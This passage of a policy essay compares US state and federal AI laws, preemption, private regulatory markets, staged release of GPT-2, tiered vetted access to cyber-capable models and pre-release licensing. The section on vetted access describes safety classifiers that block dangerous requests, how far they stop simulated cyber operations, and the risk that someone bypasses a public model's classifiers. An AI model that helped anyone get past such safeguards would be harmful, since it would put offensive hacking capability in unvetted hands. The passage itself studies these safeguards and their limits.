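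By 2030 or so, officials could ask whether New York's deadline brought earlier warnings or just less detailed reports, and whether auditors in Illinois found breaches that developers had not disclosed. The answers will be hard to interpret because the same few companies fall under all three laws, and a developer may well write one plan to satisfy the strictest, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. The disasters that the laws aim to prevent will also, hopefully, be too rare to show which law works best.

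*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares nine frameworks and calls the states important test beds. It finds that the most burdensome proposals failed, while those closer to industry practice became law. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. The veto doesn't show whether a shutdown rule would work. Legislators later dropped mandatory outside evaluation from both the California and New York laws. So far the states have tried only a narrow range of designs, chosen partly because the regulated companies found them acceptable.

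Copying narrows the range of designs further. Suppose each design has a one-in-three chance of working. If three designs succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 70 per cent, but three copies of one design still have only a one-in-three chance. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* argues that bad rules are spreading from state to state. Rules can spread quickly. California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and Tech Policy Press (2026) counts at least 14 states that passed similar laws in 2026, which left little time to learn from the first two.

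States can change course on AI rules, though not always because of evidence. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law in May 2026, before the original took effect, so nobody found out how it would have worked. California is moving towards stricter rules. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in November Newsom proposed compulsory outside oversight, baseline safety standards, a cap on AI self-improvement and an emergency power to shut AI down. Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill with a similar shutdown provision.

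### Should federal law override the states?

Congress could end these experiments through preemption, in which a valid federal law displaces state laws that conflict with it. A federal law can set a ceiling, which forbids states from demanding more than it does, or a floor, which lets them demand more but not less.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some of their broadband funding. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits the order with narrowing or rolling back legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, though it did not stop California, New York or Illinois.

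In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a bargain on AI regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that their draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI, but not how it is used, and would have subjected large developers to federal transparency and audit rules. Both provisions would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The bill that followed in July, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the change and that she might proceed without him.

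In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Juan Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues for one national rule, saying that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association for technology companies, says the costs fall hardest on small businesses, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His association estimates that preempting state rules would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on the association's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

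The size of the patchwork is also in dispute. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* cites an Institute for Family Studies survey that found states enacted 276 AI-related laws between 2023 and 2025, only 33 of which regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. Many of the rest paid for research or set up task forces. A small firm can also fall outside the frontier laws, whose heaviest duties apply to a few very large developers.

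In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue on constitutional grounds that states should police harmful uses within their borders and leave the national AI market to Congress. Both work for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Their position is weaker because courts do not always strike down state laws that impose costs elsewhere. In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court let California keep a pork rule that mostly affected farms in other states.

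Opponents of a freeze worry about timing. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told Keith's panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns against making California's law the national rule, because the law has no adequate process for updates even though its text acknowledges that it may go out of date. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposes a similar step called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the state laws into federal law and then override the states.

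Turning successful state rules into national law is a sensible way to use state experiments, but it requires waiting for the results. A national ceiling adopted now would come before New York's law had been in force for long and before Illinois had audited anyone. A national floor would let those trials continue, but it would allow only stricter rules, so nobody could learn whether a lighter rule worked just as well. Someone would also have to decide what counts as stricter. A state with annual audits and slow incident reports isn't obviously more or less protective than one with less frequent audits and faster reports.

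Londono (2026) observes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any compromise has to survive a presidential veto. Democrats will control both chambers in January 2027 but are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

### Regulators that compete

Private regulators could also try out different methods within a single jurisdiction. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose this approach to solve two problems. Legislatures struggle to turn broad aims into technical requirements, and industry bodies that can write those requirements have no democratic authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate.

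Their system divides the work:

1. A government sets the outcome it wants, such as a low rate of accidents for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve this outcome.
3. Each company must buy the services of one of them, but may choose which.
4. The private regulators develop their own methods, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions.
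5. The government audits the regulators and can take away the licence of one that fails.

One risk is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. An earlier version, Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), argues that private regulators would compete on cost and convenience but not on how well they met public goals, since the government would hold all of them to the same outcome. This works if the government can measure the outcome. Car accidents happen often enough for a government to compare two regulators, but comparing them on pandemics would mean waiting for the disasters they are supposed to prevent.

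How the government rewards regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses a game-theory model to compare two schemes. If regulators earn money only by catching unsafe companies, the companies learn to behave while regulators are watching closely, and the regulators then have less reason to keep improving their methods. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have caught, which requires the government to find out what they missed.

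California's SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, borrows part of this system. It tells a state agency to choose "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The text that GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces differs from a regulatory market in several ways:

| | Hadfield and Clark's system | SB 813 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| What government decides | The outcomes that companies must achieve | Which auditors are qualified, under criteria due by January 2028 |
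| Must companies take part? | Yes | No |
| Powers of the private body | It can set rules, monitor companies and penalise them | It assesses risks, with no power to penalise |
| Discipline for a poor performer | Government can revoke its licence | The agency can suspend or end its designation |

SB 813 therefore creates a list of approved auditors rather than a market of regulators. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A developer might still pay for an audit to help defend itself in court, where the law makes an audit relevant but not conclusive. Under an early version of the bill, certification could have protected developers from liability, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Dropping this protection reduced developers' incentives both to hire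 an auditor and to seek out a lenient one.

Auditors can accept payment from the companies they assess as long as it doesn't depend on the result, though they may still hope for repeat business. A related problem, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is that many qualified staff at private regulators will come from the AI industry and may own shares in it. The paper suggests making them sell those shares, barring recent industry employees from the regulators' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with an industry background. California's agency must consider conflicts of interest but can choose how strict to be.

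### Inviting opponents to find the flaws

Mistakes in a proposal are much easier to fix before it becomes law. Howard's essay began as a review of a policy paper, and the Institute for Security and Technology published a marked-up version of OpenAI's blueprint. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025), which Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047, showed its draft to outside reviewers before finishing its report and published their names. The reviewers included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and legal specialists.

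In a good adversarial review, critics look for the easiest way to obey a rule while defeating its purpose. The FRONTIER Act, for example, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. A critic acting as a developer might propose distilling a large model into a smaller one, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer, and ask whether the Act would cover a company that had only the smaller one. The drafters could then add a test of what a model can do or explain why they accept the gap.

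Reviewers should probably be people who actually oppose the proposal. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who sincerely disagreed with a group prompted more original thinking than someone told to argue the other side. For a licensing bill, this means asking an open-weight developer for objections rather than asking a supporter to imagine them. Large companies can afford to review every draft, but a hospital or a civil liberties group may need payment to take part. Review also can't predict whether an agency will have enough staff or whether officials will favour their friends.

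### Choosing by regret

Suppose three designs remain after this criticism, and nobody can agree on how likely serious misuse is. One way to choose is minimax regret, a rule that grew out of the statistician Leonard Savage's work in 1951. A design's regret is the difference between its loss and the loss of the best design in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the design whose largest possible regret is smallest.

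The losses in this example are invented, with higher numbers for worse results:

| Design | Loss if misuse risk is high | Loss if it is low | Regret if high | Regret if low | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict restriction | 20 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Wide access | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Staged release | 40 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 20 |

If the risk is high, strict restriction is best with a loss of 20, while wide access has a loss of 100 and so a regret of 100 − 20 = 80. If the risk is low, wide access is best with a loss of 0, and strict restriction has a regret of 50. Staged release is never the best design, but its regret is never more than 20, so it has the smallest maximum regret of the three.

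Now suppose somebody steals the model during the staged release, raising that option's loss under high risk from 40 to 80. Its largest regret becomes 80 − 20 = 60, so strict restriction is now the better choice, with a largest regret of 50. The choice switches once the staged release's loss passes 70, so it depends heavily on how well the developer guards the weights.

The method doesn't use probabilities, which helps when nobody agrees on them but means ignoring any evidence about how likely each outcome is. With the original losses, a government minimizing average loss would choose wide access if the chance of high risk was below 20 per cent, staged release up to about 64 per cent, and strict restriction above that. The numbers also don't show who bears each loss. A loss of 50 from restriction might fall on patients waiting for a new medicine, while a loss of 40 from staged release might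 fall on people in another country.

When designs are compared by their largest regret, adding one that nobody would choose can change which one wins. Suppose that after the leak somebody proposes a reckless fourth design, with a loss of −15 (a gain) under low risk and 200 under high risk. Its largest regret is 180, so nobody would pick it. But it does better than any other design under low risk, which raises strict restriction's largest regret from 50 to 65. Staged release stays at 60 and wins again. This matters to anyone who wants many proposals, because an advocate could change the result by proposing a hopeless design. Critics should check whether the same design still wins without the hopeless ones.

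### Delay, weak rules and irreversible harm

Comparing designs takes time, and California's criteria for auditors and the first Illinois audits will both arrive around 2028, more than five years after the release of ChatGPT. In the meantime, governments could adopt a provisional rule with an expiry date. But an expiry date helps people who want no rule, because they only need to block renewal. Under Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, audits would have lapsed along with the freeze on state laws. A compulsory review that leaves the rule in force until legislators replace it would avoid this problem, but it could keep a bad rule in force for longer.

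A second objection is that competing jurisdictions will weaken their rules. *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*, an article in the student publication Stanford Review, argues that states want AI investment and will cut regulation to attract it. This is plausible for data centres, which a company can build elsewhere, but less so for a law that covers any developer serving a state's residents. A developer that moved its head office would still be covered unless it also gave up its customers there. Illinois added to the California and New York laws instead of undercutting them. The danger is greater between countries, because published weights cross borders easily.

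The most serious objection is that some harms are too large for trial and error. A fishing village that sets its catch limit badly can try another limit next year, but correcting a policy after it has let someone start a pandemic is too late to prevent the harm. *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse's study of how Americans had managed dangerous technologies, offers a partial answer. Regulators could start with strict precautions, test the risks deliberately and relax the rules as they learned. The regulation of genetic engineering followed this course. Scientists paused some experiments in 1974, the US government issued strict laboratory guidelines in 1976, and officials loosened them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

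That approach suits AI only where the first step is reversible. States can safely try different reporting deadlines, audits and ways of vetting users, because legislators can replace a rule that fails. It isn't safe for rules on publishing a model that would help someone make a pathogen to vary by state, because the most permissive state would put people in all the others at risk.

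## How staged release and vetted access work

AI developers can also widen access to a model in steps, starting with strict precautions and relaxing them as they learn. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2.

### GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and released them from smallest to largest during 2019: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. The larger versions generally wrote better, and the company worried that people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains that OpenAI wanted time to study each version before releasing a larger one, and to let other researchers and the public prepare.

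Between releases of GPT-2, OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found some discussion of misusing the model, mostly among people who knew little about the technology, and this had declined by mid-May. They saw nobody write code for spam or phishing. But state-backed groups seldom plan in public, and OpenAI acknowledged it could not rule out misuse by them.

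Four research partners got early access. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news stories that GPT-2 had continued from the opening of a real New York Times article. Readers found hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 per cent of the time, and those from the two larger versions about 75 per cent of the time, roughly the same as for real articles. A second study, without the hand-picking, found that the last increase in size improved the stories less than the one before it, which made the final release look less risky than it had in February.

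More worryingly, researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing, and the new models wrote text that fitted each ideology. An existing detector of machine-written text was also much worse at recognising their output than the original model's.

OpenAI built its own detector, which was about 95 per cent accurate on text from the largest model. A detector with that accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms when machine-written text is rare. If it is right 95 per cent of the time about both human and machine text, and a machine wrote one text in every hundred, humans will have written about 84 per cent of the texts it flags.

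Solaiman and colleagues found minimal evidence of misuse and plenty of evidence of useful applications, such as correcting grammar and completing code. They also thought withholding the largest model would achieve little, because others could reproduce it. Researchers at Brown University had already published a similar model.

It is unclear whether delaying the full release of GPT-2 prevented any harm. The model may have been too weak to interest criminals, and nobody can know what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

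### From withholding information to controlling use

Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access. OpenAI had no controls to stop people modifying the versions it published, and releasing smaller versions was a crude way to limit use because they were worse at everything, including harmless writing. Microsoft researchers had a similar problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. This made the model useless to people who could not replace the code, but those who found a substitute online could use it without restriction and still get offensive replies.

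OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers and sorted proposed uses into three groups. It allowed safe uses, such as picking out keywords, and forbade others, such as spam. It judged sensitive ones, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Shevlane calls rules of this kind procedural controls, as opposed to controls built into the software. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, but this would also make the model less useful to medical students. The developer could instead leave the model unchanged and refuse customers who want it for diagnosis.

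By 2023 developers had tried enough arrangements for Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, to arrange them by degree of openness:

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | A simple interface, such as a website | Midjourney |
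| Cloud or API | An interface for programmers, sometimes with further training | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The model, but not every component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Everything, including training data | BLOOM |

Staged release fits awkwardly in this list of levels because it moves a model from one level to another. Developers also decide separately whether to admit everyone or only selected people, and they can do either with a hosted model or a download. Limiting a download to selected people works badly, as Meta found with LLaMA. Stability AI meant to offer Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Users of a hosted model can share a password or a screen, but the developer can cut them off if it notices.

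### How a developer admits a user

Anthropic's cybersecurity programmes start with testing what a model can do. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, nearly always without human guidance. The company decided not to offer the model to the public.

Anthropic gave access first to organisations whose software repairs would protect many other people. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

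Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access, and since October 2026 a wider range of security teams has been able to apply for one of them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) explains the terms. For example, a small company that tests hospitals' networks for weaknesses could apply for Defense Access, which covers investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software and confirming that a flaw is real. The company could expect an answer within a few days.

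The company would need Red Team Access to simulate attacks on its clients. Anthropic's review of its application may take a few weeks, and a qualifying company can use Defense Access in the meantime. Once approved, the company could test only systems it had authority to assess, and Anthropic would still block some actions, such as deploying ransomware. The top level, Specialized Access, is for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic reviews those applicants with the US government.

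Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that look for dangerous requests and block them, and these block less for approved customers. To measure the effect, the company ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten simulated cyber operations. Without approval, the classifiers stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34.

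With Red Team Access, the classifiers gave no protection on these tasks, so Anthropic had to rely on vetting applicants properly and monitoring what they did once admitted. The experiment doesn't show how often Defense Access obstructs legitimate work, because it tested long operations of the kind an attacker would attempt.

Anthropic keeps data from the use of its Mythos models for 30 days by default for monitoring, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. This is awkward for hospitals and banks with confidential records, so the company plans to let such customers store the data on their own infrastructure, where automated checks would still run. Until then, eligible customers whose contracts already bar Anthropic from retaining data can keep those terms, which leaves the company with less to examine if it later suspects one of them.

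As a last step, Anthropic can withdraw a model, because customers never receive the weights. It withdrew Mythos 5 when US export controls applied to the model, and later restored access for a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

### The programmes of 2026

Anthropic widened access by admitting more organisations to its restricted models and by releasing a version with safeguards for general use. In June it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. OODA Loop's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that both use the same base model, but that Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards on subjects such as cybersecurity.

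The November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are also one model, and the safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly in ordinary work. Anthropic reports that Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3 per cent on a test of scientific research tasks. By then, vetted life scientists could also apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through a separate programme.

This approach gives the public most of the benefit, but it makes the classifiers much more important. While Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview, there was no public version whose safeguards someone could bypass. By November the company was reporting that the public Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 67.6 per cent on its test of cyber operations, compared with 61.7 per cent for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Someone who bypassed the public model's classifiers would therefore have had a more capable hacking tool than vetted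 users got from Mythos 5.1.

OpenAI sought to give access to a larger group. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April it planned to expand its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, if they passed verification checks. The programme is now called Daybreak and has Blue and Red tiers. In security work, a blue team defends a network and a red team attacks it to find weaknesses.

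In September OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users within days. A few days may be enough to catch a technical fault, but not to learn much about misuse. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI planned to offer looser safeguards through Daybreak. In November it again restricted access, offering GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September.

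| Programme | Who could get in | Who chose them | Condition for wider access | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (April) | 11 launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Anthropic | Safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs | The aim, without a measurable threshold |
| Mythos 5 (June) | A small group of vetted partners, while the public got Fable 5 | Anthropic | Safeguards that keep offensive skills from the wrong hands | The aim, in general terms |
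| Cyber Verification Program (October) | Security teams, and individual researchers at the lowest level | Anthropic, with the US government for the top level | The applicant meets the requirements for that level | Who may apply for each level |
| Trusted Access for Cyber, now Daybreak (early 2026, with more tiers from April) | Verified individuals and security teams | OpenAI | The applicant passes verification, with more checks for higher tiers | A page where approved individuals can check their eligibility |

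In April, Anthropic made access depend on its own progress on safeguards, so an excluded company could only wait for Anthropic to declare itself satisfied. The October rules set conditions for applicants, who can read them and judge whether to apply. This is fairer to excluded companies, although Anthropic still decides whom to admit.

Membership grew quickly. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in June, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements. Anthropic had limited time because, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*, it expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and thought they might release them without safeguards.

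### Tiers that regulators would run

In these programmes the developer designs the tiers and can change them when it likes. Toh and Jain would give both jobs to regulators such as national AI safety institutes, with an international standards body publishing common criteria. They name their three tiers by purpose:

- **AI for Learning** covers education and training. Its systems have deliberately limited capabilities, so anyone can use them anonymously and developers can publish the weights.
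- **AI for Exploration** covers research, software development and business. Users register, and the checks on identity and use become stricter as capability rises.
- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** covers the most capable systems, for work in areas such as defence, aviation and finance. Only vetted organisations get access, the operator records what they do, and nobody publishes the weights.

A regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on four scales: its capability (*C*), its autonomy (*A*), how serious the consequences could be in its field (*D*), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (*S*). The highest rating decides the tier:

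*T* = max(*T*_C, *T*_A, *T*_D, *T*_S)

Suppose a tutoring system scores 1 for its field and its declared use, and 2 for capability. If it can also work unsupervised for long periods and act on other computer systems, it might score 3 for autonomy, which would put it in the top tier whatever its maker says it is for. Purpose can raise a system's tier but never lower it, so purpose matters less than the tiers' names suggest.

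Within a tier, access would depend on evidence of safety. A developer whose safeguards withstood attempts to remove them through training would get the broadest access the tier allows. A developer that had not yet supplied the evidence might temporarily have to accept the next tier up. In the upper two tiers, the scheme would also require developers to give access to auditors and outside testers, which is now largely the developer's choice.

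The main advantage over company programmes is that every developer in a country would face the same rules, so none could win customers by checking them less carefully. The regulator would also have no product to sell. But the scheme is hard to apply to general-purpose models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a base model, and if a regulator rated that model, both would probably go in the top tier and ordinary subscribers would lose Fable. If it rated each product with its safeguards on, Fable might go in a lower tier, but the rating would be only as reliable as the classifiers. Toh and Jain's use of the word "system" doesn't settle whether to rate the model or the product, because they apply it both to models and to the agents that people build on them.

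Toh and Jain accept that tiers concentrate capability in fewer hands, that people will leak weights, and that developers in some countries will publish theirs anyway. They claim that tiers would still make the uncontrolled spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive. That seems reasonable if regulators can test models well enough to rate them, but they admit that such testing is still immature.

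### What a stage can reveal

A limited release is a good way to expose problems that users meet often. A security team, for instance, will soon find out if the classifiers block ordinary work. The public release of Fable 5 also helped expose such problems, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* notes that the company later changed the model's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms. Specialists can also find problems that a developer would miss, as Middlebury's researchers did with GPT-2.

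Rare misuse is much harder to detect. If a developer admits 200 users and sees none of them misuse the model, the misuse rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Among a million users, that would mean 15,000 people misusing it. The public's rate could be higher still, because the developer chose the 200 for being trustworthy, not at random. A first stage with no observed misuse is therefore evidence that the vetting works, but very little evidence of what the public would do.

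A limited release also cannot show harms that appear only when very many people use a model. Cornell's experiments measured how readers judged individual articles, and could not have measured how public trust would change if such articles were widespread. Similarly, a trial with 200 security teams can't show whether the volunteers who maintain open-source software could cope with flaw reports from thousands of companies.

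Solaiman notes that substantial research into a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A developer that expects its rivals to catch up within 6 to 12 months is unlikely to wait for the slower studies. If it hosts the model, it can at least keep learning after it widens access, and narrow access again if it finds a problem. OpenAI could not have narrowed access to GPT-2 in this way, because people could download the weights and run the model themselves.

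### Those left outside

Anthropic doesn't accept individual researchers for Red Team Access, even those with a record of finding flaws, though they may qualify for Defense Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also isn't open to people on the company's free plan. The rule on individuals makes some sense because an organisation has contracts and a reputation to lose, but it excludes independent specialists with skills a large company may lack.

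Small firms can apply, but they may have nobody to handle the application and little money for the model. The price has fallen, though. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to it and $125 per million it produced, while Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40. Sending ten million tokens and receiving one million would have cost $375 in April and $120 in November.

Defenders outside the United States have less secure access. The June expansion covered more than fifteen countries, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access. But when Anthropic restored Mythos 5 after the export controls, it announced access for US organisations. A foreign hospital that relies on such a model depends on both the company and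 a government in which it has no vote.

Anthropic's main reply is that most defenders need the model's results more than direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that run Mythos in the background and give customers only a specific output, such as a list of suggested patches, so customers cannot ask for an attack program. The company also promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which often depends on volunteers.

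This works well for a hospital that wants safer software, but less well for a researcher who wants to study the model or try a method that no product offers. The results can also help an attacker, since a detailed report of a flaw shows where to attack. Anthropic intends its scanning tool for code that customers own, but anyone can get a copy of open-source code. The company says only that the risk is much lower than with direct access, which is probably right.

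Anthropic aims to process Defense Access applications within a few days. Before the October changes, a researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) reported being blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon. That is one person's experience, and even a few days is a long time for a company already under attack, as Hugging Face was in July. For routine work, such as reviewing code and fixing known faults, Anthropic says its public models are still available without an application.

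OpenAI addresses the complaint about exclusion more directly, by verifying individuals in large numbers. But each additional user is another account that somebody could steal or misuse, and checking thousands of people thoroughly is harder than checking 50 organisations.

All of these replies leave the developer to choose who gets access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets early access. The board would look for a wider range of users than a company might pick, and auditors could publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would shut them out. Shevlane suggested a similar shared hub, where experts would set the terms of access to many developers' models. Anthropic wrote in April that an independent body might be ideal for running large cybersecurity projects such as Glasswing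 in the medium term, but in October it brought Glasswing into its own verification programme.

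## Licensing and approval before release

Anthropic and OpenAI decide how strictly to vet users and can stop vetting them at any time. Licensing removes that choice by legally requiring official permission. Pre-release review is a milder tool in which a government or outside body tests the model first and may or may not be able to block it.

### The parts of a licence

Medicines offer a useful comparison, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had decades to work out what a licence must cover.

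| Part | A new medicine in the United States | The choice or difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A company wants to sell a new drug | Lawmakers can use training computation, the developer's revenue or the model's abilities |
| What the applicant must show | The drug is safe and works for a stated use | A general-purpose model has no single use |
| Who tests | The company runs trials and the FDA checks the data | The developer, an outside firm or a government laboratory could do it |
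| Who decides | The FDA | Candidates include the Commerce Department, an intelligence agency and Congress |
| Deadline | About ten months for most applications, after an initial check | A rival may release a similar model within months |
| If the agency is silent | The company must keep waiting | Current bills differ |
| Appeal | A hearing, then the courts | Some of the evidence may be secret |
| Withdrawal | The FDA can revoke its approval | This works for a hosted model but not for published weights |

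What happens when a regulator doesn't respond to an application can matter as much as the test the application must pass. Until 1962, an American drug application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, doubted the evidence for a sedative called thalidomide. She kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, and in 1962 Congress ended automatic approval.

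The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the new law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, although other researchers dispute how much of the fall the law caused.

### Company, training run or release

A licence for a company works like a bank's charter. The regulator examines the firm's managers, security and finances, and one licence covers everything the firm later builds. This system is fairly cheap to run, but the regulator learns little about any particular model.

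Officials decide on a licence for a training run before the model exists, so they cannot test it and have to judge the developer's security, its plan for stopping the run and the behaviour of earlier models. This licence is the only one of these permissions that could stop a particular dangerous model from being built, and therefore from being stolen. MAGIC, the proposed international laboratory, is an extreme version in which a single institution would hold the only licence.

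Officials who license a release can test the finished model, but the law has to define what counts as a release. Offering a model to 50 vetted firms, opening it to the public and publishing its weights carry very different risks, so approval of a hosted model shouldn't cover publishing its weights.

### The proposals of 2023

Jeremy Howard wrote his defence of open models in reply to "Frontier AI Regulation" (July 2023), in which Markus Anderljung and colleagues made the case for acting before release. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, because developers can forecast general performance better than skill at a particular task, and users discover further abilities after release by giving the model tools or training it more. They also argued that safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and that models can spread quickly once somebody publishes,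 steals or reproduces them. If they are right, punishing a developer after a disaster comes too late.

They proposed safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers were doing, and a means of enforcement, such as licensing or giving a supervisory authority the power to impose penalties.

A licensing test can miss unexpected capabilities, because a model that can surprise the people who built it can also surprise an official who has had it for a month. Regulators therefore need to test models at the start, monitor them after licensing, and have the power to withdraw a licence.

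In May 2023 Sam Altman had already told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or systems for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Neither proposal became law, and neither did S. 5616, a later Senate bill that would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain chips and rented computing power.

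### Six federal proposals in late 2026

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals they consider serious: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

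The MONITOR Act is the only full licensing scheme of the three, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but has no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models against government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

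Under Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's American AI Security Act, as MeriTalk describes it, the Commerce Department would write the regulations. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, would then examine each covered model for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

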